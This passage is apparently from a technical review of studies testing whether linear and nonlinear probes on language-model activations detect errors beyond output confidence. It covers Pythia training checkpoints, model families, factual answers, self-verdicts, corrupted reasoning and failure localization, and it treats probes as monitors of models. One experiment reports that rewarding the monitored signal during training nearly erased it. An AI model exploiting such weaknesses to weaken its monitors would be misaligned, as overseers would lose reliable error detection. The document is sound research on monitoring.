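Both models start near 0.30, and both are below 0.15 at step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers and ends at 0.246, while the 1.4B model ends at 0.106. Yet the 1.4B model predicts text better. Its final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) is 18.4, compared with 20.6 for the 1B model. Better text prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will add more.

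Carmichael concludes that the 24-layer architecture can represent the signal but that training erases it. The early scores support the first part, but support for the second depends on the checkpoint. At step 64,000, the 1.4B model scores 0.214, slightly higher than the finished Pythia 2.8B, which Carmichael classes as having a clear signal. Neither model would have counted as low if training had stopped there, but both would have at step 16,000. The gap between them is widest at the final checkpoint, the only one available for comparison with the other Pythia models.

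The deduplicated 1.4B model's final score was also near 0.10, so the low score appeared in two separate training runs. But the 1B model's score rose by 0.04 over the last 15,000 steps while its perplexity hardly changed. If such swings are normal, the three low scores in the main comparison are within 0.006 of one another partly by luck. Scoring several late checkpoints of every Pythia model would show how much the scores usually vary.

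A falling score could mean that the model has lost information about its errors or that later layers have learned to turn that information into lower confidence. Measuring how well confidence alone predicts errors at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

The signal at the start of training may also differ from the signal at the end. At step 256, the 1B model has a perplexity of 1,425 and can barely predict text. A probe that predicts its losses at that stage may be detecting something largely unrelated to the finished model's errors.

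### What other model families show

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.091. This gap is not due to the probes' starting weights, because the ranges across random seeds don't overlap (0.225 to 0.288 for Qwen and 0.084 to 0.102 for Llama). The two models differ in both architecture and training, so this comparison can't show which causes the gap.

Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.286, far above the 3B model. The 1B model has 16 layers and 32 heads, while the 3B model has 28 layers and 24 heads. Meta made both by pruning larger models and training the pruned versions to match larger models' output, and Carmichael notes that the two were trained to match different models.

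Models with the same layer count, head count and width provide a more direct test. Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet they score 0.313, 0.240 and 0.093 respectively. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, but score 0.279 and 0.105.

The combination of these three dimensions that scores low throughout Pythia leaves a clear signal in GPT-2, so the dimensions do not determine the score by themselves. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe changes which architectures score low, so "determines" is too strong a word for the paper's title.

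The gap between Mistral and Llama most likely comes from training, but vocabulary could also contribute. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Mistral's original vocabulary has 32,000, so the models split text differently and predict different units. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B uses the same one as the larger Llama models and still has a clear signal.

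Models with the same dimensions can also differ in how their parts work. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, in Pythia and Qwen 2.5. It finds that circuits are more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, than in models with standard attention. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both use grouped-query attention, so attention type doesn't explain the gap between them, but it could contribute to other differences between families.

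Carmichael also ran a permutation test on 13 models from six families and found that scores differ between families more than chance would likely explain (p = 0.006). However, three of the families had only one model each, and Carmichael treats the test as a secondary check, relying more on the Pythia comparison and on the gap between Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The test does not show that architecture causes the differences, because families also differ in training text, tokenizers and training recipes. Model size had no detectable effect. Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters all scored between 0.21 and 0.28.

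In one experiment, Carmichael kept the architecture of Qwen 2.5 0.5B the same but added a training reward for making the confidence-adjusted labels easier to read from one layer. The score fell from 0.126 to nearly zero, even though the model's perplexity improved. The starting score was already low because the probe had little training text, so this is weak evidence about how much training matters, but it suggests that rewarding the signal directly can reduce it.

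### How to separate depth, heads and recipe

Training two more Pythia models would separate the effect of depth from that of head count. The existing 1B model has 16 layers and 8 heads, and the 1.4B model has 24 layers and 16 heads. The new models would have the same width and training recipe, but one would have 16 layers and 16 heads, and the other 24 layers and 8 heads. Depth would be the likely cause if both 24-layer models scored low, and head count if both 16-head models did. If only the existing 1.4B model scored low, the cause would be the combination of the two.

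At a fixed width, doubling the number of attention heads normally halves the size of each. If head count appeared to matter, training another model with 16 heads of the larger size would show whether the number or the size was responsible. Each architecture would also need several training runs, with scores averaged over several late checkpoints, because a single checkpoint can be misleading.

To test the effect of the training recipe, researchers could retrain the same four architectures on different text with a different learning-rate schedule. If the same architectures scored low under both recipes, Carmichael's claim would be much stronger. If different architectures scored low under the new recipe, the effect of architecture would depend on the recipe, as the comparison between GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M already suggests. Carmichael proposes similar experiments, varying depth and head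 count separately and then comparing recipes at the same model size.

For now, a developer who wants to use a probe should measure the signal on the exact model they plan to monitor, with any fine-tuning already applied, rather than infer it from the model's size, family or layer count. In six of the seven pairs that Carmichael tested, the score changed by no more than 0.035 between the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. In the other pair, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it rose from 0.215 to 0.312. A low score is a reason to repeat the test with more training text before giving up on probes for that model.

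## Testing probes on factual answers

A wrong answer to a factual question is closer to what most people mean by an error than a high loss on a single token is. Each answer gets one label, right or wrong, but it is less obvious how to define the model's confidence in the answer and which activations to give the probe.

### From tokens to answers

An answer usually has several tokens, each with its own probability, so researchers have to pool them into one number. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with a probability of 0.9 for "The", 0.99 for each of the next four words and 0.5 for "Sydney", and that each word is one token. The product of the six probabilities is 0.43, but products shrink with every extra word, so they make long answers look doubtful even when they are correct. Averaging the log-probabilities corrects for length:

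$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the question and the tokens before it. The average log-probability is −0.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87 per token. Averaging in the five easy words hides most of the doubt about the sixth. The lowest token probability, 0.5, still reflects that doubt, although in other answers the least likely token may be a harmless choice of phrasing.

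A probe can read the activations before, during or after the answer. A probe on the last token of the question can pick up how hard the question is for the model, but it gives the same score to every answer the model might write. Activations during or just after the answer also reflect what the model wrote. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used logistic-regression probes at three positions in or around the answer and found consistent trends across all three, but the position can make a large difference to a probe's score.

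### Probing the words that matter

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared token positions for probing free-form answers from the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The positions included the exact answer tokens, which are those that would change whether the answer is correct if altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". For the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on the last token of the response, 0.76 on the last token of the question and 0.85 on the last exact answer token.

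Confidence also improves when it is measured over only the exact answer tokens. For the same model and questions, the AUROC of the lowest token probability rose from 0.59 over the whole response to 0.74 over those tokens. Comparing the best probe with confidence measured over the whole response would therefore have made the gap look more than twice as large as it is.

The paper's main comparison covers the two instruction-trained models. Its baselines there are raw logits and P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when a prompt asks whether its answer is correct. The probes beat all of them. The appendix adds softmax probabilities and the base models, and there the picture changes. This table compares the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens with a probe on the last of those tokens:

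| Dataset | Mistral base: confidence | Mistral base: probe | Mistral instruct: confidence | Mistral instruct: probe | Llama base: confidence | Llama base: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Movie roles | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Math | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
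| Winobias | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

On the first three datasets, which test factual recall, the probes detect errors little or no better than output confidence in the base models. The probes have a larger advantage in the instruction-trained Mistral, mostly because confidence detects errors less well there. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of confidence is 0.11 lower than in the base model, while the probe's AUROC is nearly the same. Instruction training may distort output probabilities more than activations, but the researchers also prompted the two versions differently, so the versions did not make the same errors.

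Winobias has by far the largest gap. The task is to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either follow or go against occupational stereotypes. Models tend to do worse on sentences that go against a stereotype, so a probe could predict many errors by recognising that type of sentence. A probe on the last token of the question reached 0.78 before Mistral's base version had written any answer. This information would be useful to a monitor, but it may reflect the question more than the answer.

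On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the average logit of the exact answer tokens beat the best probe in the base Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.88. The average *probability* of the same tokens scored 0.02, which would become 0.98 if its sign were reversed. Such extreme values in opposite directions suggest a quirk in how that model words its answers, and they show how much a result can depend on the choice of output baseline.

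Orgad and colleagues compared the AUROCs of probes and confidence measures but did not test whether a probe adds information to confidence. The equal scores on TriviaQA therefore don't show that the probe is redundant. The probe's higher scores elsewhere also don't show how much it adds to the information in the whole output, because the probe was trained on labeled answers and each confidence measure was a fixed formula. A classifier trained on all the token probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

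The same limitation affects the paper's finding on transfer between tasks. The researchers trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truthfulness because no score could fall below 0.5. The researchers had counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. When they subtracted the AUROC of the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, little of the apparent transfer remained. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as the three on factual recall.

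Orgad and colleagues conclude that the apparent transfer probably comes from information already in the logits. The subtraction supports a weaker conclusion, that a transferred probe alone rarely does better than confidence. A nested regression on each new dataset would show whether the transferred probe adds information beyond confidence.

### Predicting errors before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used only the last token of the question. Their probe needs no iterative training. It takes the average activation $\mu_{\text{true}}$ for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and the average $\mu_{\text{false}}$ for the rest, and scores a new activation by its position along the line between them:

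$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. A high score predicts a correct answer. About 2,560 labeled questions were enough to match the results from the full training set of more than 48,000.

The researchers trained this probe on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other datasets without retraining. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on birth years, and 0.59 to 0.77 on Olympic medals. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, it was only 0.50 to 0.60.

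The paper attributes the failure on GSM8K to a difference between factual and arithmetic correctness. But the same probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on bare sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and it may be hard to predict whether the model will get them all right. The activations seem to contain some relevant information, because probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for those trained on TriviaQA.

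One baseline asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The other, called an assessor, was a classifier that predicted the model's errors from an embedding of the question text (a list of numbers representing its meaning). The probe beat both in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and factual dataset outside TriviaQA. But on TriviaQA, an assessor using logistic regression beat the probe for five of the six models, and a nonlinear assessor beat it for all six. Much of what a probe detects on familiar kinds of question can therefore come from the question's topic and wording. The probe's advantage on new datasets is better evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model.

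Neither baseline used output probabilities, and the study did not test whether the probe added information beyond them. An output baseline would have been easy to include. At the last token of the question, the model also computes probabilities for the first token of its answer, so their entropy is available at the same time as the probe's score.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues may also have raised the probe's measured performance by counting some models' "I don't know" replies as errors. These replies clustered at the low end of the probe's scores, so the probe could predict them easily, but a user can see them without any monitor. Orgad and colleagues left refusals out for this reason.

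### First-order and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed set of comparisons between activations and output confidence on factual questions. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, borrow a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the same signal selects an answer and determines the confidence in it. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the completed answer and can mark it as wrong. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can sometimes recognise that a suggested one is wrong, which suggests that recall and recognition are partly separate.

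In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability it assigns to the answer tokens. A second-order signal could arise just after the answer, when the model has processed both the question and the whole answer.

If a well-calibrated model gives its most likely answer a probability of 30%, that probability alone is enough to conclude that the answer is probably wrong. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a purely first-order system has no basis for detecting its errors. They reason that a model that always picks the most likely token is by definition most confident in what it picked, but this only means that the system has no reason to prefer a different answer.

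Picking the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to produce the most probable answer only when answers are one token long. Suppose one name starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with one of 0.5, while another starts with 0.4 and continues with 0.9. This method produces the first name, which has a probability of 0.30, even though the second has a probability of 0.36.

#### The experiment

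Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, usually in one to three tokens, and rated its confidence in words on a ten-step scale. It got 75.5% of the questions right. Given a second prompt that repeated the question and its answer, the model judged whether the answer was correct, replying Y or N. It then answered again in response to a third prompt for the correct answer, and accuracy rose to 79.2%.

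The probe read the newline token directly after the answer in the second prompt. That token comes before the request for a verdict, so its activation could not reflect the request or the verdict itself. The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on it to predict what the model would do next, and compared them with regressions on behavioural measures such as the average log-probability of the answer and the stated confidence. The AUROCs at layer 30 were:

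| What the probe predicts | Cases | Behavioural baseline | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| Whether the answer changes, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| Whether the second answer is right, wrong answers that changed | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.605 |

The baseline for all verdicts was hard to beat because it included whether the first answer was correct, which no monitor would know. The result for wrong answers is less certain than it looks, because elsewhere the paper gives an AUROC of 0.892, not 0.958, for what appears to be the same comparison. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with 0.961 against 0.860 for all verdicts and 0.917 against 0.646 among wrong answers.

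The activation also seems to help produce the verdict. When the researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with uninformative averages, the verdicts almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the newline recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing that activation from an otherwise intact run had no effect, probably because the last answer token carried much of the same information.

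#### A predicted verdict is not a detected error

The AUROC of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will call its answer wrong, not whether the answer is wrong. Gemma answered N to only 31% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones, so a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly, with scores of 0 or 1, would have an AUROC of only about 0.65 for errors. The answer's log-probability, which needs neither a probe nor a second prompt, had an AUROC of 0.76 for errors.

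The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with whether the first answer was correct. The verdict itself had a correlation of about 0.44, calculated from the verdict rates. Although a graded score can do better than a yes-or-no one, the probe measured correctness only about as well as the verdict, which it predicted accurately.

The result of 0.958 among wrong answers is even further from measuring error detection, because the probe is only separating errors that the model would reject from errors that it would accept. The accepted errors are the most important ones for a monitor to catch, but a probe that predicts the model's verdict will tend to miss them.

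The verdict is also an output, so anyone who can run the second prompt far enough to read the probe can run it a few tokens further and read the probabilities of Y and N. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the difference between their log probabilities. For most purposes, then, this probe gives an early reading of a confidence measure much like P(True).

#### Evidence closer to accuracy

The last row of the table concerns the accuracy of the second answer. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. The probe predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614. The behavioural measures scored 0.475, which differs from chance (0.5) only because of noise, so the probe's real advantage is about 0.11. This is evidence that the activations contain information about whether the model can find the right answer, which could help decide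 when a second attempt is worthwhile. It doesn't show that the activations help detect errors, because all the first answers in this group were wrong.

Another test in the appendix comes closer. A regression predicted whether the second answer was right from the average log-probability, the stated confidence, the Y or N verdict and the share of 20 sampled answers that matched the reference answer, which estimated how well the model knew the answer. Adding the verdict probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934.

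This nested test appears to cover all questions, and on nearly all of them the first and second answers were either both right or both wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points, a net gain of about 267 answers. The significance test that Kumaran and colleagues report for this gain implies that only about 350 answers, or 5%, changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Predicting whether the second answer is right is therefore almost the same task as predicting whether the first one is.

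The gain of 0.019 is small, but the baseline is unusually strong. It includes the share of samples that match the reference answer, which accounts for much of a question's difficulty and which a monitor could not compute without that answer. But the baseline contained only the Y or N verdict, not the probabilities behind it. Since the probe's score closely follows those probabilities, the gain may come from using a graded version of the verdict instead of a yes-or-no one. Adding the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N to the baseline would show whether any of the gain remains.

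The paper doesn't list a probe trained on whether the first answer was correct, which would be the most informative test. The closest probe it lists, trained on whether the second answer was correct, scored 0.891 over all questions, compared with 0.76 for log-probability on first answers. Because the two labels are so similar, this suggests that the activations predict correctness considerably better than average log-probability does.

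Some of that lead could come from the question alone. The researchers tried to rule this out by training a classifier on word frequencies and text lengths, and it scored only 0.585. But word frequencies capture little of a question's meaning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used text embeddings instead, and their assessors scored 0.76 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, although for other models. The average log-probability may also be a weak measure of confidence. For the base Mistral model, Orgad and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.78 using the average probability of the exact answer tokens and 0.85 using the lowest, though the choice should matter less for answers as short as Gemma's.

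Kumaran and colleagues could settle most of this with the data they already have. They would need to train the probe to predict whether first answers are correct, then add its score to a regression that includes the lowest and average token probabilities, the stated confidence, and the probabilities of Y and N.

### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling many answers to the same question gives another measure of confidence, since an unsure model tends to give different answers. But some errors appear in almost every sample. If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may say so every time, and measures based on disagreement will rate the answer as reliable. A probe that detected such errors would be especially valuable, because the output shows little sign of them.

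These errors also seem difficult for probes to detect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of response. The probes recognised cases where the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but their AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for cases where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

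The same researchers used their error probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. In one of these groups, the model usually gave the same wrong answer but was correct at least once. Majority voting fails on such questions almost by definition, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Still, the result suggests that a probe can sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, as long as that answer appears among the samples.

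*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that the detection methods it evaluated, including a probe on the model's own activations, perform poorly on these self-consistent errors. The probe was a small neural network, so the poor performance is not just due to linear probes being too simple. A plausible explanation is that a model produces a false fact it has learned thoroughly in much the same way as a true one, so its activations would contain little that distinguishes the two.

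A second model may not have learned the same false fact. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* therefore gives the first model's answer to a second model and trains a probe on the second model's activations. This significantly improved detection of self-consistent errors, both on the kind of data used for training and on other data.

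The improvement comes from consulting a second model with different knowledge, so it doesn't show that the first model's activations contain information missing from its output. To test whether the second model's activations are needed, the comparison should include the probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. If that probability is low for most self-consistent errors, a monitor could catch them without a probe.

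## Testing probes on reasoning and corrupted context

When a model solves a problem in steps, it reads its earlier steps before writing the next one, so one wrong result can make every later step wrong. A monitor that detected the error could stop the model from building on it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether linear probes can detect such errors, using arithmetic problems in which an earlier result was wrong but not marked as wrong.

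The researchers generated 500 problems of two to four steps from 12 templates, then made 1,400 traces, or written-out solutions, from them. Every step is correct in 500 of the traces, while the other 900 contain a wrong result at one step and all later steps follow from it. The errors are of five types: a result one too high, the wrong operation, the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and the wrong side of a percentage (such as 70% instead of 30%). Logistic-regression probes learned to separate corrupted contexts from clean ones.

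| Model | Probe: is the context corrupted? | Best output signal: same question | Probe: will the corruption spoil the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

All the values are AUROCs. The output signals are six measures, such as entropy and average log-probability, taken over the tokens the model writes next. As in the study by Orgad and colleagues, the comparison favours the probe, because only the probe has trained weights. One of the signals, the highest entropy of any token, may not have worked, because it scored exactly 0.500 on both questions for both Llama models, as a constant signal would.

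### The wrong number is visible in the text

Much of the probes' success at detecting corruption doesn't depend on anything the model computes. Before the first layer, an activation in these models represents only the token at its own position. Averaging these activations over the whole context gives a rough count of the tokens it contains, without their order. Corruption can change this count. For example, a result ten times too large has an extra digit, and a wrong unit adds a word that the clean version lacks. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe on this average had an AUROC of about 0.91.

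Goel and colleagues argue that the signal comes from the model's computation, because a probe on the last token scores 0.500 before the first layer and about 0.89 after it. But all the prompts evidently end in the same token, so a probe on that token cannot tell them apart before the first layer. That layer's attention can then copy information about earlier tokens to the last position. The score of about 0.89 is close to the 0.91 from simply averaging the tokens.

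The probe's score rises to 0.99 in later layers. The model may be checking the arithmetic there, or the same surface clues may be easier to decode. A classifier trained on the text of the context would help distinguish these explanations. A short program that recalculates each step would also be a strong alternative to the probe for this task, and it needs no access to the model.

The researchers tested whether the probes had only memorised what each type of error looks like. They trained the probes on four error types and tested them on the fifth, and the AUROC was at least 0.916 for every combination of model and error type. Results that were too high by one were generally the hardest to detect, with AUROCs of 0.916 to 0.992. The probes scored 1.00 on wrong units and on results ten times too large in all five model variants.

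This is good evidence against a separate detector for each type of error, but the probes could still be using the text. The templates draw their numbers from fixed sets, so many correct results probably recur across problems. A probe could learn which results usually appear in clean contexts and flag unfamiliar ones, whatever kind of error produced them. Holding out whole problems changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, but the training and test problems still came from the same 12 templates, so holding out whole templates would be a harder test.

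### Why detecting corruption doesn't predict failure

Suppose a model is asked for the total price of 3 boxes of 4 pens at $2 a pen, and its context includes the false claim that the boxes contain 13 pens. It will answer $26 if it uses the 13, or the correct $24 if it recalculates the number of pens. The context is equally corrupted in both cases, so a perfect corruption detector would give both the same score.

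The near-chance results in the last column are unsurprising. Every corrupted context had the same label in training, so the probe wasn't trained to give higher scores to those that would lead to a wrong answer. A probe trained on whether the answers were right or wrong might still predict this from the same activations.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict whether an error in a reasoning step would carry through to the final answer. It altered a step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B and used another language model to judge whether the error carried through. The probes read activations just before, at and after the change. On balanced data, they were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Activations therefore seem to carry information about what a model will do with an error, but beating a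 constant guess doesn't show that they add information beyond the model's confidence or the text.

The last column also covers only some wrong answers, because Goel and colleagues count a failure only when the model is wrong with the corruption and right without it. In standard mode, the models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of their wrong answers were on problems they would have failed anyway and don't count. The reported accuracies fit a test of 86 problems per condition. If the failure test used the same problems, no model had more than about 27 possible failures, too few to rule out a modest ability to predict them.

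Having the model regenerate the corrupted step confirms that the corruption often did not cause the wrong answer. After regeneration, the probe flagged between 32% and 39% of traces, down from nearly all, but accuracy improved little. On 65 corrupted traces with Qwen 2.5 3B, regeneration corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 correct ones wrong.

### Wrong solutions or hard problems?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes directly on whether the final answer was wrong. Nine models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. A logistic-regression probe read the last token of each solution. It learned from 100 problems, and the researchers tested five of the models on 200 others. They compared the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B with several measures of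 confidence:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.676 |
| Confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, so a user could hardly have used it to tell them apart. The probe's lead over output confidence is one of the largest in any study of reasoning, but it is for the model with the best result. Probes on the other four models tested on new problems had AUROCs between 0.724 and 0.852. In a separate analysis of 89 solutions, the paper gives 0.800, not 0.953, for the last token of Qwen 2.5 3B's solutions, and it doesn't explain the difference.

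#### Solutions without an ending

Some of the 0.953 may come from solutions that the model never finished. Yuan and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens. A solution cut off at that limit has no final answer, so it probably counts as wrong, and its last token comes from the middle of the working. A probe on the last token could easily detect this cutoff.

Two other results also suggest that the probe may be detecting unfinished solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 35% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is hard to explain unless many of the larger model's solutions ran out of space. On Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe trained on only ten problems reached an AUROC of 0.917, so it may have needed only a simple cue. The obvious baseline is to check whether the solution contains a final answer. Repeating the comparison without unfinished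 solutions would show how much of the probe's lead remains.

#### Comparing solutions to the same problem

A probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard problems. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen 2.5 3B produced both right and wrong solutions to 18 of the problems. The average error score was 0.481 for the wrong solutions and 0.278 for the right ones, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65.

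The gap was 0.69 standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.13 for Qwen 2.5 14B. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the right solutions had higher error scores than the wrong ones, though with only 14 mixed problems this could easily be chance. The probes for some models therefore detect something about the particular solution, but most of the 0.953 seems to come from differences between problems.

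An experiment in choosing between solutions supports this. For each problem, the researchers sampled 12 solutions from Qwen 2.5 3B and kept the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. This gave an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A perfect selector would have reached 88%, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's choices were slightly worse than random. A probe that ranked solutions to the same problem with an AUROC near 0.95 should have done far better.

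#### What the text classifier did not see

Yuan and colleagues also tried to show that the signal is hidden from readers. After only the first step of a solution, their probe had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier that used word frequencies in that step had 0.590. They call the difference a "concealment gap". But the activation at the end of the first step also reflects the question, through attention, while the classifier received only the step's text. Some of the gap could therefore be information about the question, which readers can see. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the question too, preferably as a text embedding.

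*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) has a similar result. After the model had written eight tokens of reasoning, a baseline combining next-token entropy and length had an AUROC of 0.59, and a linear probe beat it by more than 0.21. The model can hardly have made a mistake in eight tokens, so the probe must be relying largely on the question. The probe also reads the last layer, so the full set of output probabilities might contain most of the information it uses, even though their entropy does not.

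### Diagnostic, not causal

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates whether the reasoning is going well, but changing it doesn't improve the reasoning. They base this on four experiments, including the choice among sampled solutions.

In another experiment, while the model was writing, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest version lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6. When they asked the models to revise every answer, accuracy fell by 3 points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1. Finally, they transplanted activations from correct solutions into new attempts. Mixing the two sets equally reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

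These experiments don't all test whether the signal is causal. Choosing among finished solutions requires only an accurate score, so the poor result suggests that the probe is bad at comparing solutions to the same problem. Asking for a revision tests whether the model can do better on a second try. The transplant shows that mixing activations from two solutions is disruptive, but almost any large change to the activations might have been disruptive too.

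Subtracting the probe's direction is the most relevant test of whether the signal affects the model's reasoning, but the results are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the transplant experiment, subtraction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which the paper doesn't discuss. These percentages fit a sample of 15, so the gain would be two more correct answers. The experiments give no good reason to think that editing the signal would fix errors, but they are too small and indirect to rule out an effect on reasoning. A monitor can use the signal in either case, because the signal only has to predict errors.

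### A strong baseline from the written text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with the written text on a much larger scale. Qwen3 4B and 8B, in thinking mode, each produced 144,000 solutions to 35,854 hard math problems. The probe was a small transformer with about 16 million parameters, rather than a linear probe. It read activations from two layers at every step and predicted whether the final answer would be right.

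The main baseline was a classifier built from decision trees that used 11 features of the written solution. These included how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the same features.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
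| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Activation probe after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would have to beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The probe led by 0.035 for the smaller model and 0.036 for the larger one. Both intervals exclude zero, so the lead is real, but it is smaller than the required margin. The probe would have passed if the researchers had compared it only with logistic regression, which it beat by 0.059 and 0.071, and had not tried a better classifier on the same 11 features.

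The last row shows the probe's AUROC after a regression removed the variation in its score explained by solution length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. These variables account for part of the probe's performance, but much of it remains.

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, so the probe adds some information. But the researchers didn't compare the probe with output probabilities on this task, so the study can't show whether it detects errors that output confidence misses.

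#### Which failures the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong solutions into three types by having the model continue from many points in each solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point. In the first type, the continuations almost never reached the right answer, even from the start, so the problem was beyond the model. In the second, they could reach it until a particular step, but almost never after that. In the third, they could still reach it from every point tested.

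The probe missed a wrong solution if it gave it at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Type of failure | Missed, Qwen3 4B | Missed, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These rates are high partly because of the cutoff. At least 80% of all solutions were correct, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

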